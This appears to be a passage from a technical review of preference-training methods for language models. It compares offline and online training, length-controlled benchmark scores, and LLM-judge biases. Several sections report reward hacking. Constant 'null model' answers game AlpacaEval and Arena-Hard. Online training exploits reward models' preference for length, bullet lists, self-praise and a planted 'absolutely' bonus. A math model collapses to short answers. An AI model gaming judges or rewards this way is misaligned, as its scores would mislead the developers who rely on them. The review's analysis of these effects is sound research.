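Dividing by length makes a response's score depend on the average log-probability of its tokens rather than on their number. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. With $\beta=2$ and average log-probabilities of −1.0 for the preferred response and −1.5 for the other, the scores differ by 1. If $\gamma$ is also 1, the loss is still 0.69, so training continues to widen the gap. Meng and colleagues found that dividing by length was crucial, because without it the model wrote longer and worse responses.

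*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the likelihood of a response to separate verbosity from the rest of the response's content. It reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that SimPO's division by length prevents length bias, but warns that a model trained without a reference model can drift more freely. Evidence for the first claim is mixed. On Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues' SimPO model wrote slightly shorter answers than their DPO model and led it by 4.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, SimPO led DPO by 9.9 points on raw win rate but only 5.3 after length control, which suggests almost half of the raw lead came from longer answers.

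Human votes also give SimPO some support. Meng and colleagues' best model, based on Gemma 2 9B, rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after SimPO training. But its answers had also become 17% longer, and Arena voters, too, may prefer longer answers.

SimPO can also make responses too short. In Lu and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, a small SimPO model wrote 15 tokens per response on average and sometimes answered a request with just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred its answers to those of the starting model in 78.9% of comparisons. The DPO model wrote about 250 tokens per response and won 74.5% of the time. On summarization, SimPO's short answers won only 33.3% of the time. An LLM judge's preference for longer answers thus depends on the prompts and on what the other model wrote.

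These tests may be unfair to SimPO, since Lu and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same across the methods they trained on the larger models, and Meng and colleagues found that such methods need careful tuning. This objection doesn't apply to the public SimPO version of Llama 3 8B. Lu and colleagues measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval at 43.4%, up from 22.9% for the starting model. But its average on five other benchmarks fell slightly, from 61.1 to 60.5, and its score on GSM8K, which tests mathematics, fell by 2.1 points.

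Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, isolated the effect of length normalization by adding it to DPO and keeping the reference model. Average response length fell by 10%. The raw win rate barely moved, from 42.3% to 42.4%, so the improvement was visible only in the length-controlled rate, which rose from 41.9% to 44.3%.

### Constant answers and the judge's taste in style

Controlling for length doesn't make a judge reliable. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text whatever the instruction. One had a raw win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The length correction raised this to 86.5% because the text was short, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The same null model scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the best verified entry.

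Zheng and colleagues had to attack the judge deliberately to get these results. Constant answers that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to discover such an attack, particularly when the reward comes from a different model. The experiment matters more for leaderboards open to dishonest entries than for comparisons between DPO and PPO, although it confirms that an answer can score high without addressing the question.

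Style is a more likely problem in ordinary training. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges on Arena-Hard rate answers overall and on five qualities. Across four judges, the average correlation with a model's overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These correlations do not by themselves establish that style determines the verdict. A judge that likes an answer overall may then praise its style too, and better models may write better prose. Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers directly. They rewrote the responses of the highest-scoring model in several ways and had the judge score them again:

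| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Duller, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized brevity almost five times as heavily as a factual error. GPT-4o mini, which shortened the answers, was instructed not to remove or alter any factual claims, but it may have cut useful explanation along with the padding. A factual error is also easy to miss in a long answer, especially if the judge lacks the correct information.

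Leaderboards judged by a language model can agree with human voters without closely tracking correctness. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between rankings on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Arena-Hard's correlation with benchmarks that check answers was lower, at 0.51 for LiveBench and 0.40 for HELM. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern is consistent with judges and voters sharing some preferences that have little to do with correctness.

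In principle, the length-control regression could handle style as it does length. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for other known biases, such as a preference for lists. Someone must first identify and measure each bias, which is easier for length than for tone.

### The case for longer answers

Length control can also remove credit for valuable information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges respond to the amount of information in an answer, and that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more of it. They describe quality as a combination of information and "desirability", which covers features such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity.

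To test this, they repeated GPT-4's answers, which tripled their length without adding information, and the win rate against the originals fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for more thorough answers, with no other restrictions, raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2%.

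The repeated answers are good evidence that judges do not choose answers by word count alone. The rest of the argument is weaker because Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction, and almost any new text adds some. A user with a simple question may not want the extra text. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose the longer answer while people chose the shorter one.

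Their alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, stores baseline answers of several lengths and compares each response with one of similar length, so no one has to estimate what the judge would have preferred had the lengths been equal. With Tulu 2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, DPO still improved on SFT, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval, where length had exaggerated the gain.

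Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a chatbot may reasonably count useful extra detail as an improvement. Correcting for length is more appropriate when comparing training methods, because a developer who wants longer answers can ask for them in the prompt.

### Can length create parity or reverse a ranking?

In several published comparisons, the correction changes which of two methods scores higher or how far apart they are. The scores below are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent. CPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adds an SFT loss. The last pair compares a fixed reference model with one updated during training.

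| Starting model | Methods | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO, SimPO | 43.9, 44.6 | 43.7, 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO, CPO | 24.9, 28.8 | 26.8, 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO, SimPO | 24.9, 34.8 | 26.8, 32.1 |
| Tulu 2 13B | DPO, DPO with updated reference | 10.7, 12.2 | 15.0, 14.2 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the first pair, DPO and SimPO, were 0.6 points apart on raw win rate, well within sampling error. But DPO's answers were 24% longer, and SimPO led by 4.8 points on length-controlled win rate. These results came after three epochs of training. After one epoch, SimPO led by 3.8 points on raw win rate and 10.0 on length-controlled win rate. Further training lengthened DPO's answers by 15% and closed most of the raw gap, though DPO's length-controlled win rate also rose.

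On Mistral, CPO was 3.9 points ahead of DPO on raw AlpacaEval win rate but 3.0 points behind after length correction. Arena-Hard scores, which Meng and colleagues did not correct for length, also favored CPO, by 6.3 points. If they had reported only Arena-Hard and raw AlpacaEval scores, the two results would have seemed to support each other, even though both might reflect the same length bias.

Every method in the table is offline, but the same thing can happen between an offline and an online method. If the two methods tie on raw win rate, the one with shorter answers is probably better at equal length. If the winner's answers are much longer, its lead may shrink or disappear at equal length.

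PPO's 10.1-point lead in Ivison and colleagues' study was length-controlled. They published two conflicting scores for the Tulu 2 starting model, 5.0 and 10.4. The lower one was probably a raw win rate, since Lu and colleagues measured the same model at 5.1% raw and 10.0% length-controlled. Lu and colleagues' DPO model similarly rose from 10.7% to 15.0% with length control, presumably because its answers were still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. If PPO's answers were longer than DPO's, as Lambert's remark suggests, PPO's raw lead would have been larger than 10.1 points.

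The correction may still have left some length bias in the PPO score. In Dubois and colleagues' prompt experiment, asking the five models listed above for more detail changed their length-controlled win rates by −0.5 to +5.0 points. PPO's lead was twice the largest of these changes, so length could account for all of it only if PPO lengthened answers much more than a request for detail does, or if the regression failed badly for this model.

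Style is harder to rule out. PPO's reward and the benchmark both reflected GPT-4's preferences, so PPO could have gained by learning the tone and layout that GPT-4 rates highly. Correcting for length would not remove that part of the gain.

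## One model trained on chat and on mathematics

PPO's 10.1-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 could come from its loss or reward rather than its fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, kept the DPO loss, and varied the age of the responses. They did this with chat prompts and again with mathematics problems, so the online gain can be compared across the two tasks.

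### Two tasks, one loss

The chat prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model wrote several responses to each, and Athene-RM-8B, a publicly available reward model, scored them. DPO used the highest-scoring response as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection from which the researchers removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. A checker marked the model's solutions, and DPO trained on one correct and one wrong solution for each problem, both picked at random. Training skipped any problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong.

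| | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts available | 1,000 | About 257,000 |
| Reward | Athene's score | Correct or incorrect |
| $\beta$ in DPO | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Reference model, offline DPO | Fixed | Fixed |
| Reference model, semi-online and online DPO | Fixed | Updated |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

The chat comparison is cleaner because the reference model stayed fixed in every run. On mathematics, online and offline DPO differed in both their responses and their reference models. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was also ten times weaker on chat, which let the chat models change more and may have made the online gain larger.

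### A larger gap on chat

Math500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AMC23 contains problems from a 2023 school competition. All scores below are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval: GPT-4-1106, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4-1106, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3, 32.0 | 21.3, 27.8 |
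| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2, 39.4 | 38.3, 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6, 61.1 | 59.4, 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7, 58.5 | 60.7, 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1, 62.8 | 60.1, 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2, 59.1 | 55.0, 54.3 |

In the paper's main chat table, 38.3% and 60.1% are the Arena-Hard scores of offline and online DPO with GPT-4-1106 as judge, although the headings present them as AlpacaEval win rates with GPT-4o as judge. A later table gives 62.8% for the same online model with GPT-4o. The error terms also fit this reading, since the caption lists standard errors for AlpacaEval and confidence intervals for Arena-Hard.

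Moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on Math500, 3.2 on NuminaMath and 4.1 on AMC23. On the chat benchmarks, it added 29.9 or 23.4 points on AlpacaEval and 21.8 or 12.2 on Arena-Hard, depending on the judge. Contrary to the usual pattern, the gains were larger on chat than on math, ranging from about 2.4 to 6 times the gain on Math500.

However, points on AlpacaEval and Math500 are not directly comparable, and all the methods changed the chat scores more than the mathematics scores. Offline DPO raised the Math500 score by 6.3 points and online DPO raised it by 11.3, so offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain. The share was 44% on NuminaMath and 55% on AMC23. On chat, it was between 44% and 46% on three of the four measures and 24% on the fourth, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o. By this measure, offline DPO fell short by a similar proportion on both tasks. The results are strong evidence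 that offline DPO does not match online DPO on chat, but weaker evidence that chat needs online training more than mathematics does.

Random variation in the sampled solutions is unlikely to explain the Math500 gap. The researchers averaged over 50 solutions per problem and list errors of 1.6 points for offline DPO and 1.2 for online DPO. These errors look like the spread across single passes through the benchmark, so the averages are probably more precise than the errors suggest. If 1.2 were the error of a 50-pass average, single passes would have a standard deviation of more than 8 points, but with 500 independent answers it should be about 2. But repeating the training could also change the scores, and the paper gives only one result per setting.

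The small number of chat prompts may have widened the chat gap. With 32 prompts per step, the 1,500 training steps made about 47 passes over the prompts. Online DPO used new responses on every pass, while offline DPO may have reused the same pairs repeatedly. On mathematics, one pass would have taken about 4,000 steps. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the harm from overfitting, but an offline run on 48,000 different chat prompts would be a fairer test.

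### How fresh the responses need to be

Semi-online DPO kept most of the gain from online training. On Math500 it scored 58.9% with $s=100$, which updated the generator's weights only about 40 times per pass over the data. On chat, semi-online DPO with $s=10$ came within 2 points of online DPO on AlpacaEval with both judges, and within 1 point on Arena-Hard with GPT-4-1106 as the judge.

The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, where $s=10$ was 7.4 points behind online DPO and only 4.8 ahead of offline DPO. Updating the generator every five steps nearly closed the gap with online DPO, but lowered the AlpacaEval scores by almost 3 points compared with $s=10$. Each setting was run only once, so it's hard to tell an effect of $s$ from chance differences in training.

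On mathematics, the choice of loss made little difference when the responses were freshly generated. GRPO and online DPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct solution with every wrong one, and combining the resulting loss with GRPO's. Neither changed the reward substantially. On chat, online DPO led GRPO on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it led by 5.1 points when GPT-4-1106 was the judge, but GRPO led by 3.9 points when GPT-4o was.

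GRPO can perform worse when it trains on older responses. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Sampling responses every 64 steps instead of every step made the model significantly worse, although it saw the same amount of data. They then limited how much each token's probability could differ from the reference model's before computing the loss, and periodically updated the reference model. With these changes, the model trained on older responses scored 59.3% on Math500, the same as the fully online model.

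When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics without updating the reference model, online DPO became more likely to collapse into very short answers, and the reward on held-out problems fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so they earned more reward.

Even in the mathematics runs that avoided this collapse, the model's responses became less varied. The entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible words, fell sharply in the semi-online and online runs. It fell less in the chat runs. The offline run showed no fall, but its entropy was measured on responses from the starting model, so the measurement could not have detected one. The accuracies in the table are averages over single attempts and would not reveal a loss of variety.

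### The chat gap in other experiments

Liu and colleagues also found large online gains on chat. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM, a different reward model, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge for AlpacaEval 2. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training for DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The ratio for DPO in the Llama 3.1 experiments is about 1.6 with either judge.

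Their offline responses came from other models, so the gap may partly reflect a poor match between the data and the starting model. But when they changed the loss as they had for mathematics, updating the reference model at every step, training on the same offline responses matched online training. Some of the chat gap can therefore be removed without fresh responses. The change worked less well on responses that had a low probability under the starting model.

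Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used WildChat too, with about 7,500 prompts and the Skywork reward model. They mainly asked whether models should plan before answering a chat prompt, but they also ran DPO, PPO and GRPO without planning. Their DPO is offline because they sampled its responses once from the starting model, though they call it "on-policy". They first trained each model with SFT on about 6,000 responses written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

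These are the scores for the runs without planning, with DPO first, then PPO and GRPO:

| Model before SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6, 40.2, 46.7 | 15.6, 17.6, 18.8 | 51.4, 42.0, 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37.2, 50.9, 45.6 | 36.2, 40.6, 50.6 | 71.2, 62.5, 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.5, 35.5, 51.0 | 63.2, 61.6, 65.0 | 44.7, 46.0, 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.4, 37.4, 41.6 | 64.4, 64.6, 65.8 | 62.1, 63.8, 63.0 |

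On average, GRPO scored 12.3 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.2 points higher on MATH-500. Most of the MATH-500 difference came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On IFEval, which uses rules to check whether responses follow instructions, GRPO scored 7.5 points lower than DPO. On average, PPO also scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MATH-500 and lower on IFEval, but by smaller margins.

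All these models trained only on chat prompts, so whether the online methods look better or worse depends only on the metric. The IFEval result also fits Ivison and colleagues' experiments, in which PPO seems to have scored worse. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response follows an instruction such as not using commas.

This comparison is less controlled than the one with a single DPO loss. The KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for PPO and GRPO, so the online models could move further from the reference model. This difference may explain some of their gains and losses.

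The reward model can also determine whether online training helps. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B with ArmoRM in place of Skywork. On WildBench, another chat benchmark scored by a language model, with a scale from −100 to 100, the SFT model scored −10.6, GRPO with Skywork 33.2, and GRPO with ArmoRM −10.2. On AlpacaEval 2, GRPO added 4.1 points with ArmoRM and 19.9 with Skywork. But online training with ArmoRM produced a large gain in the experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the reward model's quality alone can't explain the difference.

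Online DPO doesn't always show a gain on Arena-Hard either. In *AERO* (2026), a study of how to use fewer preference labels, online DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 18.2% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which was not clearly different from the starting model's score. Online DPO on Llama 3.1 had gained 22.6 points on the same benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge and 38.8 with GPT-4-1106.

### Better answers or higher scores

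Responses grew longer during the online and semi-online chat runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to Athene's bias towards longer responses, which the model learned to exploit. To limit the effect, they kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized Athene reward on about 470 held-out prompts. The AlpacaEval win rates are also adjusted for length. After both steps, length is unlikely to account for most of a 23- or 30-point gap, but the paper omits the raw win rates, which would help to show how much the AlpacaEval adjustment changed.

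A model can exploit features other than length. Bhaskar and colleagues measured how GRPO with Skywork changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, again without planning. Answers grew by 166 words on average and gained about seven bullet points. The share that ended by inviting the user to continue the conversation rose by 18 percentage points, and the share that praised themselves rose by 11. The length correction directly addresses only the increase in length.

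The same researchers tested how quickly online training exploits a flaw in the reward. They added a bonus for responses containing the word "absolutely". The share of responses containing it rose from about 3% at first to 19% after 70 steps and 95% after 100. An offline method could learn the same preference from a few examples, but it would not collect new rewarded examples as the word became more common in the model's responses. Some of an online method's lead on chat could come from this kind of feedback if the judge favors the same features as the reward model.

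Lanchantin and colleagues chose Athene for its record in ranking responses by preference, but they do not report how often it agrees with the judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o. The size of the measured improvement also depends heavily on the judge. From the starting model to online DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 55.8 points with GPT-4-1106 and by 30.8 points with GPT-4o.

A comparison with a larger model gives another reason for caution. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval after online chat training, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 43.5%. Training on 1,000 prompts probably did not make the smaller model that much better as a general assistant. The 70B model was still ahead on Arena-Hard, by 56.4% to 50.4%, and on Math500, by 67.2% to 35.0%.

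People's preferences may not match the judges' scores. On WildBench, the judge scored the GRPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B that didn't plan its answers well above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at 33.2 against 16.3. But in a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts by Bhaskar and colleagues, people preferred the 70B model's answer 60% of the time. The 95% interval for the smaller model's win rate is about 26% to 54%, so the two may be equally good, but people's choices don't support the judge's ranking. The version of the 8B model that planned its answers beat the 70B model, also by 60% to 40%. None of these comparisons included an offline model.

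Online training is probably better than offline DPO here, since it led with two judges on two benchmarks. The size of the lead is much less certain, but the 12 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o is a safer estimate than the 30 points on AlpacaEval.

### Mathematics after chat training

After online DPO on WildChat alone, the model scored higher on chat but lower on mathematics, a decline that chat benchmarks alone would not have shown. Its Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o rose from 27.8% to 50.4%, while its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0% and its AMC23 score fell from 23.7% to 15.0%.

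Training on mathematics alone, by contrast, did not harm chat performance. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0% to 36.2% and the Arena-Hard score from 27.8% to 34.9%. Lanchantin and colleagues report no transfer between chat and mathematics in either direction, but the 7.1-point gain on Arena-Hard is larger than the error intervals can account for. The gain may come from the mathematics and code prompts in Arena-Hard.

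It isn't clear how much mathematical ability the chat-trained model lost. The model is supposed to end its response with its final answer in a fixed format. If it has learned to finish with a friendly remark, or to write until it runs out of space, it could lose marks on problems it can solve. Counting the responses without a readable answer would test this. It is also unclear whether offline DPO on chat does less damage, because the researchers ran these cross-task tests only on models trained online.

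Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite effect. GRPO on chat prompts raised all four models' MATH-500 scores above their SFT scores. Part of this gain reversed losses from SFT. SFT cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 45.2% to 28.8%, and GRPO raised it to 50.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, SFT cut the score from 74.6% to 54.0%, and GRPO raised it only to 65.8%.

Recovery doesn't fully explain the result, because the Llama model finished 5.4 points above its original score. Chat training therefore doesn't always harm mathematical performance, although the same model dropped by 12.4 points in the WildChat experiment with Athene. That experiment used a different reward model and ran for up to 1,500 steps, compared with 120 here. Training length is a plausible cause of the difference, because a longer run gives the model more time to exploit its reward, but no one has varied length separately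 from the reward model.

### Training on both rewards

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models on both tasks with online DPO, either one after the other or together. The chat scores here use GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
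| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

The model trained on mathematics and then chat has the highest AlpacaEval score and the lowest Math500 score. The chat stage lowered its Math500 score to below its level before mathematics training. Training on both tasks together avoided this. The resulting model scored only 1.4 points below the mathematics-only model on Math500 and had higher scores than the chat-only model on both chat benchmarks.

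The higher chat scores may come from differences in data and training limits rather than from mixing rewards. The chat-only run used 1,000 WildChat prompts, while the combined run used 50,000 and the mathematics-then-chat run used 100,000. All the runs that trained on both tasks also allowed longer responses and could last up to 15,000 steps, ten times the chat-only limit.

The chat-then-mathematics model's 11.9-point rise in Arena-Hard score during its second stage is harder to explain in this way, because that stage contained no chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a mathematics reward helps with the mathematics and code in the chat benchmarks. Their choice of checkpoint may also have helped, since they selected it by the average of the mathematics and Athene rewards.

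When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the training length equal, mixing did not help chat. They ran GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B for 120 steps with chat prompts, mathematics problems or an equal mixture. Without planning, the model trained on the mixture scored 21.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 21.5% for mathematics alone. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 36.6%, against 46.7% for chat alone, so its gain over the SFT model was about half as large. The lower chat score isn't surprising, because the mixed run spent only half its steps on chat, but it suggests that extra training contributed to the higher chat scores in the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct runs.

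All the mixed runs in both studies were online. A developer could just as easily combine chat and mathematics pairs in one fixed dataset, but neither study tested whether offline DPO on such a dataset would also protect mathematics performance.

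## Offline training on reasoning, code and search tasks in 2026

Offline DPO gained about half as much as online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. Several groups have since trained models offline for harder mathematics, web research and programming, and some have concluded that online training is unnecessary. Their scores are often high, but most of these groups did not train an online model from the same starting point, so their results do not show that offline training matches online training.

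The source of the fixed responses also matters. Responses from the starting model are on-policy at first, while those from people or other models are off-policy from the first step.

### A mathematics model trained in two offline stages

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, began with SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model. The result, PCL-Reasoner-V1, was the starting model for the second stage. It wrote eight solutions to each of 6,068 hard problems, and another language model checked the answers. After the researchers dropped problems with only correct or only wrong solutions, they had 14,512 correct solutions and 15,703 wrong ones. They trained on these for about 3.4 passes with the loss

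$$L=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar p_i,\qquad \bar p_i=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log \pi(y_i^t\mid x_i)\Big)$$

The reward $R_i$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $\bar p_i$ is the geometric mean of the solution's token probabilities. The gradient of $\bar p_i$ is $\bar p_i$ times the gradient of the average log-probability, so a wrong solution with $\bar p_i = 0.1$ gets one-ninth the weight of one with $\bar p_i = 0.9$. Training therefore acts less strongly against a wrong solution as that solution becomes less likely.

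The researchers tested the model on AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. The standard error of each difference is at most about 1.6 points, so the 2025 gain could be due to chance. Answers became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025.

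Lu and colleagues claim that their method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they cite scores for online models instead of training one. Skywork-OR1-32B, which used online training, scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, 12.3 points below PCL-Reasoner-V1.5. But PCL-Reasoner-V1 was already 10.9 points ahead of Skywork-OR1-32B before the second stage, so most of that lead came from SFT on DeepSeek's solutions. A fair test would run GRPO from PCL-Reasoner-V1 on the same 6,068 problems. Lu and colleagues expect the quality of the best solutions in the dataset to limit how much offline training can improve a model, and they recommend it for models that are already strong.

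### A web research agent trained with DPO

A research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and deciding what to look for next. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one from Qwen3-8B. They first ran SFT on 33,000 research sessions recorded from proprietary models. This model then attempted the tasks several times, and a language model scored its sessions. They paired the two best sessions for each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

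The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt, as judged by an LLM. GAIA tests general assistants, the two BrowseComp benchmarks require finding facts that are hard to find online, and HLE contains difficult expert questions. XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA also test web research. Another group trained WebExplorer-8B, a model of similar size, first offline and then online. Zhou and colleagues evaluated it themselves.

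| | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker after SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all six scores slightly. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the 3.9-point gain there is four questions. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA with the longest setting, which suggests that evaluation settings can matter as much as DPO did.

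Each 8B model leads on three benchmarks. The models differ in training data as well as method, so this split is weak evidence about the effect of online training. That effect varied widely among other models in the same comparison. An online stage raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-V2, a 30B agent, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. OffSeeker's 2.4-point gain from DPO is between these two changes.

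The OffSeeker researchers ran GRPO for 50 steps on an 8B model after SFT. They tracked its score on a sample of BrowseComp-ZH, but used the run to estimate costs and did not compare its result with DPO's. The 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but this excludes data collection. Under the assumptions they use for other systems (15 searches per task, at $1 per 1,000 searches), the 33,000 SFT sessions alone would have cost about $500. Developers can reuse those sessions in later experiments, while each new online run incurs new search fees.

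### Code models trained on human submissions

In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026), the fixed data for the code experiments came entirely from people. It consisted of 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems in CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests, with a record of whether each one worked. A program that passed every test received a reward of 1. The others received between −0.1 and −1, with the lowest reward for programs that did not compile.

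They compared each program's reward with those of three others for the same problem, then normalised the difference to get an advantage $\hat A_i$. The loss is the average of $-\hat A_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$, a standard online loss applied here to old data. They trained six base models, without SFT, for ten passes each. These are the scores on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, with one attempt per problem and the best learning rate for each model:

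| Starting model | Before training | Best score (pass) | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 48% (4) | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 13% | 54% (2) | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64% | 79% (1) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 56% | 57% (5) | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3% | 34% (4) | 11% |
| Code Llama 7B | 0% | 9% (1) | 0% |

Some of these gains probably come from learning to answer in the expected form. The 6.7B DeepSeek model solved only 3% of problems while the 1.3B version solved 56%, which is unlikely to reflect the larger model's ability. In the paper's examples, the Qwen 0.5B model repeats the question and adds unrelated words before training, but writes a normal function afterward. In an earlier study by the same group, *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026), the same 0.5B model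 scored 36.2% on MBPP before training and at most 39.4% after similar offline training, while the 7B model stayed at 64.4%.

The earlier study also compared offline training with SFT on the same kind of human data, which the later one did not. On APPS+, a version of the APPS problems, the 7B model's scores with one attempt were:

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
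| SFT | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Offline training with rewards | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% |

SFT alone accounted for most of the improvement on the two easier levels. Using rewards and wrong programs helped mainly on competition problems, where scores remained very low.

Neither study trained an online model. The later study's closest comparison is with published results for two earlier methods, CodeRL and PPOCoder. Its 0.5B Qwen model improved more on APPS than those methods did, but they used a different model with 770 million parameters and trained it on APPS itself.

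### When and why the code models collapsed

Qwen 0.5B did best at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, where its MBPP score peaked at 48% after four passes, then fell to 38%, 9% and 0% over the next three. The collapse came sooner with larger models or higher learning rates. DeepSeek 6.7B, trained at $3\times10^{-5}$, fell from 26% to 0% in a single pass. At $2\times10^{-6}$, Qwen 0.5B didn't collapse, but its score never rose above 0%.

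Anand and colleagues found that the variance of the log-probabilities of the training tokens rose sharply in the failed runs. The variance ended below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates and above 3,000 in two of the runs that collapsed. They also measured how far the token in the training program scored below the model's top-scoring next token. This gap started near zero and grew for both correct and wrong programs, though usually faster for wrong ones.

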